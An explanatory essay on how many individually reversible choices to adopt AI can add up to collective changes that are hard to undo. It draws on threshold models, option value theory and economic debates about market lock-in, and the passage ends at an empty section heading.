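# How individually reversible choices about AI can add up to irreversible collective change

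## How can choices that each person can undo add up to a change that nobody can undo?

The "tyranny of small decisions" is a situation in which many small choices, each sensible when someone makes it, add up to a large outcome that the same people might well have voted against. The American economist Alfred Kahn named it in a 1966 essay. People and organisations mostly adopt artificial intelligence (AI) through small choices like these. A student tries a writing assistant, a shop lets software approve small refunds, or a hospital stops training people for a task that a machine now does. Whoever makes such a choice can usually reverse it, but that does not mean everyone together can reverse the combined result.

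Kahn started from the example of a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s, where he taught at Cornell University. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it ran in all weather and was the most reliable way into town. People drove, flew or took the bus in good weather and took the train in bad weather. Fares did not cover the cost of the service, so the railway closed the line, to the dismay of commuters. *A Closed Road* (Futility Closet, 2016) dates the closure to May 1959.

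Kahn blamed a mismatch in the size of the decisions. Each traveller decided about one trip, and no single trip could determine whether the line survived, so nobody buying a plane ticket had any reason to think about the railway's future. The railway had one all-or-nothing decision to make, and it had to rely on ticket sales. Nobody asked the travellers whether they wanted to keep the line or lose it, which was the question they cared about. Kahn wrote, in a passage that Futility Closet reprints, that consumers can fall victim to "the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

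Kahn also proposed a test, which was to ask each person how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service, and compare the answer with what they really spent. In a hypothetical example, 100 people each spend $120 a year on fares but would each pledge $200. The railway collects $12,000, although its users would pay $20,000 to keep it. If the line costs $15,000 a year to run, it will close even though its users would have covered the cost. If it costs $25,000, closing it is the right decision, however much people miss it. Kahn had little evidence about Ithaca itself, since he relied on introspection about what he would have pledged. He was not opposed to markets, and he later chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board while it ended its regulation of American airlines.

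### A bus route with a hundred riders

A made-up case makes the second problem in the Ithaca story easier to see. A bus route has 100 riders and needs 50 to keep running. One rider buys a car. If she dislikes driving, she can take the bus again the next morning. Her choice is individually reversible, meaning that one person could undo it without too much sacrifice if everyone else stayed as they are now. The same is true for each of the first 50 riders to leave, because the route still has the 50 riders it needs. When the 51st rider leaves, only 49 remain, and the company closes the route.

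The 51st rider to leave did the same thing as the fifty before, and probably didn't know they were the 51st. Yet all hundred people have now lost the bus, including the 49 who never stopped riding it. One person who changes their mind can't bring the route back by returning to the stop. 50 people would have to return at once, and each of them would have to believe that 49 others will.

Delay makes the closure harder to reverse. On the morning after it, 49 people still want to ride the bus and the company needs 50, so service might resume if one more person changes their mind and someone calls the company. A year later, many of the 49 have bought cars or taken jobs somewhere else. The company still needs 50 riders, but far fewer people would now ride without persuasion.

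Whether a person can undo a choice depends partly on what other people are doing. The condition "if everyone else stayed as they are now" is a safe assumption when one rider leaves, but it is false when 51 do. A collective transition is a change in how a whole population lives or works that results from many separate choices. It is collectively reversible only if enough people can in practice go back together. A change can also be reversible collectively but not individually. For example, a country can change which side of the road it drives on, but a single driver cannot.

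### Thresholds

Two social scientists worked out the general form of such cases in the 1970s. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling studied either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. The title refers to an ice-hockey player who told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, that he did it "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Schelling defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by switching together even if nobody else follows. On the bus route, k is 50. He showed that when a choice benefits people more as more of them make it, there can be two stable outcomes, with everyone on one side or everyone on the other. The worse outcome can last indefinitely because everyone is waiting for the others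 to move.

Schelling also distinguished k from a larger number, the group size at which everyone else wants to switch too. A group between the two sizes benefits from switching, but the rest stay where they are. A return can therefore be partial. Fifty people who want a bus can have one while the other fifty drive. Moving everyone requires what Heal and Kunreuther, in *Social Reinforcement*, call the smallest tipping set, the smallest group whose switch carries the whole population from a bad equilibrium to a better one.

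Schelling's hockey players are all alike, but in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gave people different thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must do something before that person does it too. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot stops after one person breaks a window, though the two crowds are almost identical. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less, then r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops where F(r) = r.

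Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does. Everyone can end up using a product even if many of them would rather it had never caught on. His simple model also doesn't cover rioters who go home, so describing a return requires another set of thresholds, the number of others who must return before each person will. Suppose the former bus riders would all like the bus back but will give up their cars only if it is running. Each of them then has a threshold of 49 others, and because nobody has a threshold of zero, the return never starts.

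So far, the best measured evidence that such traps actually occur comes from social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept using it, and the average among users was $59. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. Users would pay an average of $28 for that to happen. The same questions about smartphone map apps produced no such reversal, so it is unlikely that the wording created the result. The dollar figures deserve less weight than the shift from requiring payment to being willing to pay, because the students were valuing a four-week break that many of them doubted would happen.

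A similar pattern appears with AI. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) measured how much parents would pay for unrestricted AI tools for their teenagers' education. The journal version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, covers about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Parents would pay more when more of the other teenagers used AI, and the researchers put the effect of these social forces at more than 60%. Information about other families barely changed parents' beliefs about the tools' quality, which suggests that parents were responding to pressure rather than taking other families' use as a sign that the tools were good. When the researchers told parents about possible harms, support for banning AI in schools rose but individual demand did not change, so Kahn's gap between the small decision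 and the large one appeared in the same people. This shows that few of these families would want to go back alone, but not that they couldn't.

### Four ways a way back can fail

Economists call a state locked in when it persists because leaving it is costly, even though another state would be better or the original reason for it has gone. Markets can become locked in through increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people use it. Things other than cost can also prevent a return to an earlier state.

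A rule may stop people from going back to what they did before. For example, the council might ban buses from the high street, or an insurer might refuse to cover work that no software has checked. Whoever made the rule can repeal it, and if nothing else has changed, repeal is enough to let people go back.

People may also be unable to return to the old way, even if they want to and are allowed to, because it no longer physically exists. Abandoned Rails' *Ithaca to Geneva, NY* lists one of Ithaca's lines among the country's disused railways. Photographs taken there in 2008 show a station with the railway company's name, "Lehigh Valley", still above its doors. A passenger car beside it is lettered "The Black Diamond", after the express that ran between New York and Buffalo until 1959.

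Where the old way still exists and is legal, returning to it may be too hard for two different reasons. One is the ordinary switching cost, which is what a user must spend or give up to move from one product, practice or way of life to another. The other is the difficulty of acting together. Fifty former riders might all be ready to sell their cars, a modest sacrifice, but none of them can make it on behalf of the other 49. A return can therefore be easy if the whole group acts together, yet impossible for any member to bring about alone.

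Finally, nobody may want to go back. The riders may like their cars, or those who remember the bus may have moved away, and the people who replaced them never think of it. This is not obviously a problem. If people tried both and prefer the new way, the transition was a success. But if the wish to go back faded because nobody left has experienced the old way, people's contentment is weaker evidence of success. An observer will have trouble telling the two cases apart because people behave the same way in both.

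The obstacles also tend to accumulate. In the first months after the closure, the riders have only a coordination problem. Then the company sells the buses, the council gives the bus lane to cars, and eventually people stop asking for the service. A remedy that would have worked at the start, such as a sign-up sheet for fifty names, no longer works.

Few of these failures are irreversible in the strict sense that no amount of money, time or agreement could undo them. The extinction of a species comes close, as does the death of the last speaker of an unrecorded language. Someone could still reverse the loss of the Ithaca railway by buying the land and laying track. Many cases lie in between, such as the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts, an example given by the ecologist William Odum, who applied Kahn's idea to the environment in 1982. Almost half of these marshes disappeared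 between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of small conversions, though nobody ever decided to destroy them. People can restore some marshland, but the work is slow and expensive.

Much of what people call irreversible about AI is probably just slow or expensive to reverse. It is still worth worrying about, because a reversal that takes fifteen years is useless to someone who needs it next winter, and one that nobody will pay for won't happen. But we can replace the yes-or-no question of whether a change is reversible with several that have answers: how long a reversal would take, what it would cost, who would pay, and what people would do in the meantime. We can also ask how much to spend in advance on keeping reversal possible, which is the subject of the theory of option value.

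### What a return from AI would need

The simplest of these choices is using an AI assistant for writing or reasoning. A writer can stop at any time, but going back to working alone requires three things: the skill to do the job, enough time, and readers who believe the work is unaided. Skills can weaken without practice. If editors and colleagues have reset their deadlines to the speed of assisted work, the unaided writer will be late. Readers may also doubt that the work is unaided. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave up their own money to punish others for using language models. They punished heavier use more, and they punished people who reported low use more harshly than people whose low use they could observe. A writer who goes back to working alone may therefore get little credit for it, and being honest can't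 fix this, because the suspicion comes from what readers assume about everybody.

People need more in place to take back decisions they have handed to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Someone must still have the authority to decide and know enough to decide well, records must show why past decisions were made, and the work must move slowly enough for a person to step in. A firm can preserve all of this internally and still find the work moving too fast if its customers and suppliers also run agents and expect answers within seconds. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, calls the general pattern "delegation lock-in", in which people who would prefer to check an AI's output come to accept it by default because checking puts them at a disadvantage once most others have stopped. The argument is theoretical, with no supporting data. Hila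 also describes a stable alternative in which a persistent minority of careful users keeps the lock-in from becoming complete. As in the bus route example, whether the change can be undone then depends on whether that minority is larger than k.

Of these choices, dropping trained staff or manual procedures is the one whose reversal depends on the most things surviving: people who can do the work, people who can teach it, written procedures, working equipment, and enough real cases to practise on. A single hospital that lets its specialists go can reverse that choice by hiring from a nearby hospital, but only while nearby hospitals still employ some. Training courses need a minimum number of students, so when enough employers stop hiring, the course closes for all of them, including those that never stopped. Manuals and retired staff may allow someone to rebuild the course, but its first graduates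 would arrive some years after the hospitals needed them.

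## What is the option to go back worth?

A hospital that pays staff to keep practising a task a machine now does may never need their skill. But keeping the skill has option value, the extra worth a course of action has because people can change it after learning more. Economists can calculate option value, at least in simple cases, and can say when it is zero.

### Train seats, valleys and widgets

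Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, dealt with goods that people buy rarely and can't predict needing. A seat on the Ithaca train in a snowstorm is one such good. Weisbrod argued that people who might want such a good one day would be "willing to pay something for the option to consume the commodity". The railway collects none of that money through ticket sales, as Kahn pointed out.

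Zeckhauser (1969), in *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, found a flaw in this. Weisbrod had assumed a seller who charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. Buying from such a seller leaves nobody better off than going without, so nobody would pay in advance for the chance to buy. Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, agreed, but thought Weisbrod had noticed a real problem with more ordinary causes: sellers can't charge each buyer their maximum, and people who value a service leave others to pay for it. By the same reasoning as Zeckhauser's, a way back is worth something only to people who would still be better off after counting what they must give up to return.

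Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, came to the idea through land, as did the French economist Claude Henry in the same year. Someone must decide whether to develop a valley now or leave it wild. Development is permanent, but the owner of a wild valley can still develop it later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the argument out in two periods. Let B(0, θ) be the later benefit of a wild valley and B(1, θ) the later benefit of a developed one, where θ stands for whatever nobody knows yet. An owner who learns θ before choosing will pick whichever is better in the event. An owner who has to choose without knowing θ can only pick whichever is better on average. The difference between what the two can expect is the option value:

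E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

The value of the option to go back is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always do what they would have done without them. This value also doesn't depend on the person being averse to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a theory of business investment on similar reasoning in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Pindyck's 1990 paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* has the simplest example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. Fisher showed that the widget calculation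 and the valley calculation have the same form.

The irreversibility effect is the idea that people who expect to learn more should, for now, choose in a way that keeps more of their later choices open. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) defines it by comparing two decision-makers, one of whom will get better information than the other. The effect holds if the first choice of the one who will get better information is at least as close to the most flexible choice as the other's is.

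The effect depends on the outcome being uncertain and the decision-maker being able to learn more and still act on it, since otherwise waiting gains nothing. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the effect for all-or-nothing choices. Economists have disagreed about how far it extends to choices of degree, such as how much of a valley to develop. Narain and colleagues argue that real exceptions are unusual, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one, when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

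When the choice is about AI, waiting may not satisfy the learning condition. Hanemann points out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. A school that wants to know what AI tutoring does to its pupils won't find out by waiting unless some other school tries it. It may therefore learn more from a reversible trial than from a delay.

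### A worked example

Suppose that adopting an AI tool has a 0.6 chance of going well, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 chance of going badly, which is worth −12. Not adopting is worth zero. If adoption is irrevocable, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, so it is just worth doing. If the adopter can go back without loss once the outcome is known, the bad case is worth zero instead of −12, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The option to go back is worth the difference, 4.8.

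| Terms of adoption | Value of adopting | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable | 1.2 | 0 |
| Free reversal | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Reversal costs 5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Free reversal, but a one-half chance that the adopter can't or won't go back | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Reversal costs 5, with the same one-half chance | 2.6 | 1.4 |

All the figures in the last column are calculated as 0.4 × r × (12 − c), where c is the cost of reversal and r is the chance that an adopter for whom things went badly is both able and willing to go back. Adopters can usually make a reasonable guess at c, which is a switching cost, but r is much harder to estimate because it depends on what everyone else does in the meantime and on how the adopter changes.

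The formula works here because even irrevocable adoption is worth more than zero. If the loss were 20 instead of 12, irrevocable adoption would be worth −2 and a sensible person would decline. With free reversal, the same tool would be worth 6. A reliable way back therefore protects people who regret adopting and also makes it reasonable to try things that would otherwise be too risky. A society that keeps its old practices alive can reasonably adopt AI faster.

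### When the chooser changes

The one-half chance in the table covers both people who can't go back and people who no longer want to. Treating them alike may be a mistake.

Suppose that half of the people for whom adoption goes badly get used to it, and come to rate their new situation at +2 instead of −12. Adoption with a free way back is then worth 3.6 by the standards they started with and 6.4 by the standards they end up with, even though everyone behaves the same way in both calculations. The option to go back is worth 2.4 in both, because only the people who stay unhappy use it. It is worth nothing to those who get used to adoption, whichever standards we apply, because they will never use it. A right to return therefore doesn't help someone who is afraid of being won over. They would need something stronger, such as a trial that ends on a fixed date and puts them back in their old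 life before they decide again.

The adopter faces an even earlier problem in estimating the numbers. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it and would never go back, but they are judging as vampires, and a human can't know what being one is like. Paul concludes that nobody can make such a choice rationally by predicting how much they will enjoy the result. They can only decide whether they want to find out who they would become. Using a writing assistant doesn't transform people in this way, and most AI adoption probably doesn't either, but growing up with an AI companion or spending a career without ever drafting an argument alone might.

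There is a strong argument that a change is vindicated if people are content with it afterwards. They have lived both ways, so their judgment is better informed than that of their earlier selves, who had lived only one. Almost all education would fail a test that discounted acquired tastes, since pupils who learn to love mathematics often had no wish to.

The opposing argument starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for cases like this, in which people stop wanting what they can't have without noticing that this is why. Contentment that comes about this way would have followed almost any outcome, so it is little evidence that the outcome was good. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman made a different objection in 2009. Parents who decline to cure a baby's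 deafness may raise an adult who is glad they declined, because that adult reasonably values his or her actual life. It doesn't follow that the parents chose well, since the same child, if cured, would have grown up just as glad of the cure.

Elster proposed a test to tell learning from adaptation. Someone who has learned that they prefer the countryside will still prefer it after moving back to town, while someone who has merely adapted will come to prefer the town again. This seems to be the right test, but it is hard to apply fairly to a skill, because a person who returns to unaided work after five years will be bad at it at first and may dislike it for that reason alone. The test also requires that the old way still exists. If people stay with a change when they could leave, that is some evidence that it was good for them, but it is hardly any evidence if they couldn't leave. Use can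 be misleading, as it was for the students who used TikTok but were willing to pay to have it removed from their campus.

An option that one person will never use may still be worth something to others. It lets outsiders judge whether those who stayed are content or stuck. It also serves people who never came to like the change, and children who have not yet formed a view. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) formally models this last case by assuming that nobody knows what people will want in future. The resulting option value can be a strong reason to conserve something, and under some conditions it has the same effect as applying a lower discount rate to future benefits. Zeckhauser adds that many people would pay to live in a town with a symphony orchestra they will probably never hear, because they like knowing they could go.

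### Who pays for the way back

Zeckhauser used blood banks to explain how a private good can also benefit the public. Only one patient can use a given unit of plasma, but a stockpile protects everyone who might need it. Working without AI is similar. A translator who does so sells her hours to one client at a time, but a few thousand such translators, with their teachers and their habits of checking each other, protect every client who might one day want to stop relying on AI.

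Each person who leaves the old practice weakens that protection a little and doesn't have to compensate anyone for it. Suppose that 1,000 people each have an option to go back that is worth 4.8, and that each departure lowers the chance that the old practice survives by one-thousandth. Each departure then reduces the value of everyone else's option by 0.0048, which is too little to notice but adds up to about 4.8 across the other 999 people. Someone who gains 2 by leaving will leave, and the group will be 2.8 worse off. In the bus route example, all the harm came with the 51st departure. But if riders don't know their place in the sequence, each should still count an average share of the harm.

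The option to go back is only partly a public good, because people who keep up their own skill retain some of its value for themselves. Adopting AI can also help others, since early adopters find out whether a tool works and everyone else can use what they learn. A society therefore needs some people to try the new way and others to keep the old one going. Early adopters usually get a better tool, while holdouts, who work without AI where most people rely on it, mostly end up working more slowly, so there will probably be too few holdouts unless someone pays them.

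Insurance can replace the option to go back only if enough people are unharmed by the change to compensate those who regret it. In Zeckhauser's example, each of 100 households owns a $10,000 house and has another $10,000 in other wealth, and exactly one house burns down each year. A fire engine that would prevent all damage rents for $12,000 a year. Because the households dislike risk, each would pay up to $138.15 for the protection, or $13,815 in total. They still shouldn't rent the engine, because a mutual insurance pool would cost them only $100 each. But if fires spread, so that each year there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that every house burns, the pool is useless because nobody is left to pay the claims, and the households should rent the engine. When every hospital loses a skill, rather than just one, the loss is like the fire that burns every house.

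### When going back is not worth protecting

Keeping the option to go back is not always worthwhile. In Pindyck's example, waiting is better only if the factory costs more than $642. Below that, the income lost during a year's delay outweighs the benefit of knowing the price, and the firm should build at once. A hospital that delays a better diagnostic tool for a year loses a year of better diagnoses, and some of its patients will die before it decides. Spending on the old way of working can also be irreversible. The OECD makes this point about policy costs in general, citing fishing fleets as equipment with only one use. Years spent training people in a manual procedure are also hard to recover if nobody ever needs it.

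Standing still may not be possible. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) compares humanity to a rocket in midair. Hovering would save fuel and seem more stable for a while, but the rocket would crash when the fuel ran out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and reach orbit. Keeping things as they are is also a gamble if the present state of the world is itself dangerous, for instance because people are dying of diseases that AI might help to cure.

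Some changes are good partly because they are permanent. Smallpox still killed about two million people in 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against it. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Governments could then save money by no longer vaccinating everyone, as long as the disease didn't come back. In terms of the worked example, the chance of regret was close to zero, so an option to return was worth almost nothing, and may well have had negative value. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still keep the virus, and people have argued for decades about whether they should destroy it, because anyone who stole it could bring smallpox back. The formula for option value can't produce a negative number, but it applies only when whoever holds the option shares the interests of the people it affects.

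That assumption is central to a debate among longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Some have argued for preventing human extinction because of its option value. They reason that if we can't tell whether humanity's future will be good, we should keep humanity going, because wiser descendants can always change course and extinction is final. Bostrom similarly stresses the need to keep deliberating about what matters and to avoid irrevocable mistakes in the meantime.

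Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept the argument but give it modest weight. Their test case is the decision whether to colonise space. Later people would decide better than we could only if they had better values, understood more, or were more willing and able to act together on moral grounds, and they would hold back only if they passed a fairly high threshold on all of these. People that good would probably colonise space in a decent way anyway. The worst futures are those controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who won't use the option. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled this, with a 90% interval for the value of the future running from −0.9 to 0.9, the option was worth 0.07. If the future's value follows a bell curve centred on zero, the option would be worth about 0.22 if people always chose correctly, so bad decisions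 remove roughly two-thirds of its value.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same point more strongly, arguing that if the people in a terrible future had the motivation and coordination to stop, their future would probably not be so terrible. In the worked example, suppose that adopters can always go back when adoption has gone well, but have only a one-in-ten chance of going back when it has gone badly. They can go back in 64% of all cases, but the option is worth only 0.4 × 0.1 × 12 = 0.48, a tenth of what it would be worth if they could always go back, because being able to go back adds value only when adoption has gone badly.

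Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes at length, rejects the simple form of the argument but still thinks option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". A commenter objected to the post's title, because the criticism applies to preventing extinction and not to every attempt to keep options open. That objection seems right. The AI case is also easier in one respect, because a single hospital or profession can go back to an older practice if the means survive, while giving up space colonisation would require a whole civilisation to restrain itself. But the criticism still applies wherever the change damages the judgement people would need to notice that it had gone wrong.

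*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) also doubts that later people will converge on good choices. A dictator who feared being persuaded, for example, could refuse to learn what is right. It still concludes that people should take more care over what becomes permanent. It proposes postponing some irreversible decisions, for instance through treaties that lapse unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. In its example of a conflict between safety and openness, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century, but would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts, through lost diversity and more authoritarian control. On these invented numbers, humanity should refuse, because refusing leaves 99% of the expected value and accepting leaves 95%.

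## How do markets get locked in, and how often does it happen?

Economists have studied the difficulty of reversing a change that turns out badly mostly in markets with competing products. They broadly agree on how a market could settle on a worse product and stay there, but they have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens.

### How a small lead decides a market

The standard model comes from the economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued this first version, the paper went through 14 rewrites over six years. A journal published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

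Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People adopt one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each person knows what both technologies currently offer, chooses the one that suits them better and keeps it. Half the adopters are R-types, who initially prefer A, and half are S-types, who initially prefer B. Each technology improves as more people use it, because use exposes faults and makers fix them. The order in which the two types arrive depends on what Arthur calls "historical small events", and nobody can predict it.

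The payoffs below are invented. Each past adopter of a technology adds 2 to what it offers the next person.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 2 × (past adopters of A) | 5 + 2 × (past adopters of B) |
| S-type | 5 + 2 × (past adopters of A) | 8 + 2 × (past adopters of B) |

Suppose the first two adopters happen to be R-types, and both take A. An S-type who comes next would get 5 + 4 = 9 from A and only 8 from B, so the third adopter takes A whatever their type. This third adoption makes A better still, so everyone afterwards takes it too. B can win in the same way, but it needs a lead of three, because R-types prefer A more strongly than S-types prefer B. Until one technology has the lead it needs, each adopter takes their favourite, and the lead moves up or down by one at random.

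This process is a random walk with absorbing barriers. A wins if its lead reaches 2 before B's reaches 3, which has a probability of 3/(2 + 3), or 60%. On average, the first six adopters determine what everyone after them chooses. Averaged over the two types, A is worth 1 more than B at any given number of users, so the market settles on the worse technology 40% of the time, even though no adopter makes a mistake.

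The loss can be much larger if one technology has more room to improve. Suppose that each adopter of B adds 3 to its payoff instead of 2. Two R-types at the start still lock the market into A. If the 101st adopter is an R-type, that person gets 210 from A, but would have got 305 from B if the first hundred people had all chosen it. Nobody will start using B now, because a newcomer would still get only 5 or 8 from it. A subsidy of 10 would have been enough to get the first adopter to choose B, while getting the 101st to choose it would take about 200.

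Lock-in doesn't happen when a technology gets worse or more expensive as more people adopt it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, where builders use up the best dam sites first. People then tend to choose whichever option has fewer users, and both survive. Both can also survive if they stop improving early. If each technology in the table stopped improving after its first user, neither could ever win over the other's natural supporters.

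Arthur's adopters choose once, so his model explains why newcomers keep joining the leader but not whether existing users could leave. It also assumes that nobody owns either technology. A firm that owned B could give it away to the first few customers and recover the money later, and critics' arguments against lock-in stories rely heavily on sellers doing this.

### Waiting for others, and paying to leave

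A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that buyers of such products have to guess how many others will join, and that these guesses can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects a product to fail, it will fail, even if everyone would have liked it. They also found that firms with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with smaller rivals' products, because doing so would give away their main advantage.

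Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in the same year whether users would abandon an old standard when all of them would be better off with a new one. Suppose that two firms each earn 5 on the old standard and would each earn 8 if both moved. A firm that moves alone earns 2, and the one it leaves behind earns 3. If each firm knows the other's payoffs, one will move because it knows the other will follow. But a firm that is unsure whether the other likes the new standard will move only if it thinks the chance of being followed is above one half. If both firms think the chance is 40%, neither will move, even though both want to. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia". When both firms want the change, as they do here, they would solve the problem by telling each other so.

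In a later paper they described the opposite failure, excess momentum, in which people adopt a new technology too readily because they ignore the harm to those who stay with the old one. The bus riders who bought cars ignored the harm to the 49 who kept riding. Most warnings about lock-in concern people who stay with an old product too long, but the same neglect of other people's interests can lead a society to drop its old ways of working too fast.

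Switching costs can hold customers in place even when they don't care what anyone else chooses. Suppose leaving a supplier costs a customer $30. The supplier can then charge almost $30 more than an equally good rival before the customer leaves. Paul Klemperer, who worked out much of this theory in the 1980s, pointed out that suppliers who foresee these profits will compete for new customers with discounts. If they discount by the full $30, the customer pays no more overall than in a market without switching costs. In their 2007 survey, Farrell and Klemperer accept that this early competition can replace ordinary competition, but find that it often does so badly, and cautiously favour compatibility. Customers lose if they didn't foresee the price rise. They may also miss out on a better product that arrives later, because it has to be at least $30 better to be worth switching to.

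These costs can be large even when switching only requires filling out a form. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), Benjamin Handel studied employees of a large American firm that had changed the prices of its health plans. For some employees, one plan became a worse deal than another regardless of their health, yet most of those already in it stayed. The average employee behaved as if switching cost about $2,000.

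### The keyboard argument

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's telling, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that his typewriter's metal bars would jam less often, and Remington produced about a thousand of the machines. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it.

In his 1985 essay *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard a famous example of lock-in. Later typewriters no longer needed the layout, and in the 1930s August Dvorak designed one that was supposed to be much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. If that was right, employers had passed up a large, easy gain for decades.

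In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence. They found that the Navy study had poor controls and that Dvorak, then the Navy's expert on such matters, had probably been involved in it. In a better-controlled government study from 1956, ten typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then received further training, the QWERTY group improved more. Supporters of the Dvorak keyboard accuse the man who ran that study of bias, but the ergonomic research that Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed put the keyboard's advantage at only a few per cent.

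As a rough estimate from those figures, suppose Dvorak saves 5% of typing time and takes 100 hours to learn. Someone who types for an hour a day would save three minutes a day and need 2,000 days to recover the time spent learning. For most people, staying with QWERTY is therefore a sensible choice rather than a case of lock-in. A full-time typist would break even in about 250 working days, so professionals may have missed out on a modest gain. Almost any computer can now be switched to Dvorak in its settings, but very few people do this.

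### What counts as harmful lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis drew a general lesson in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the order of past events, but they argued that this alone shows nothing wrong, and they sorted such outcomes into three degrees:

| Degree | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | History decided the outcome, and nobody lost by it | A country drives on the left |
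| Second | People chose sensibly on what they knew and now regret it, but changing would cost more than it is worth | A firm buys a good machine a year before a far better one appears |
| Third | A better outcome was available at a worthwhile cost, people knew enough to reach it, and they still didn't | The QWERTY keyboard, if the Navy's figures had been right |

Anyone who says that a market has failed, or that a government could improve on it, needs to show third-degree path dependence. Liebowitz and Margolis thought economists had found almost no convincing cases of it.

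The test is a fair way to decide whether to blame markets, but it is very hard to pass. Getting people to act together takes effort, so a sceptic can always say that a change which didn't happen wasn't worth organising. The test also excludes outcomes that people regret through no fault of their own, which matter a good deal when the question is whether a society can go back. In the worked example of the AI tool, irrevocable adoption was a reasonable bet worth 1.2, and the unlucky 40% who lost it would be in a second-degree position. But free reversal would have been worth another 4.8 to each adopter in advance. If someone could have kept the old practice going for less than that, and nobody did because each person left it to others, the missing way back is a third-degree failure even though adopting the tool was not.

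### How common is it?

Nobody has a reliable count of how often markets get locked in, because researchers tend to write about markets they already suspect are stuck. Several famous cases look weaker on inspection. The Betamax video format reached the shops before VHS and still lost. IIASA describes Betamax as technologically better, but its first tapes held only an hour, while VHS tapes held two, enough for most films. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that recording time was what buyers cared about.

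Broader comparisons also favour the sceptics. In *Does Quality Win?* (2009), Gerard Tellis, Eden Yin and Rakesh Niraj found that market leadership changed often across 19 categories of computer products and services, and that the new leader was usually the product whose quality had overtaken the old one's. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan reported laboratory experiments in the same year in which small groups moved to the better of two platforms even when the worse one had a head start. The market data are the stronger evidence, because a small group that plays many rounds can learn to coordinate in a way that millions of strangers can't.

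A more persuasive case for lock-in comes from farming. *Sprayed to Death* (1996), by Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby, compares chemical pesticides with integrated pest management, which relies partly on insects that eat the pests. A farmer who stops spraying alone gains little, because the neighbours' chemicals also kill the useful insects. Growers in some places did switch, mostly after pests had become resistant and spraying was already failing. A seller's discount could not remove this obstacle to switching, because one farmer's way of working depended on everybody else's.

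### Students who would pay to lose an app

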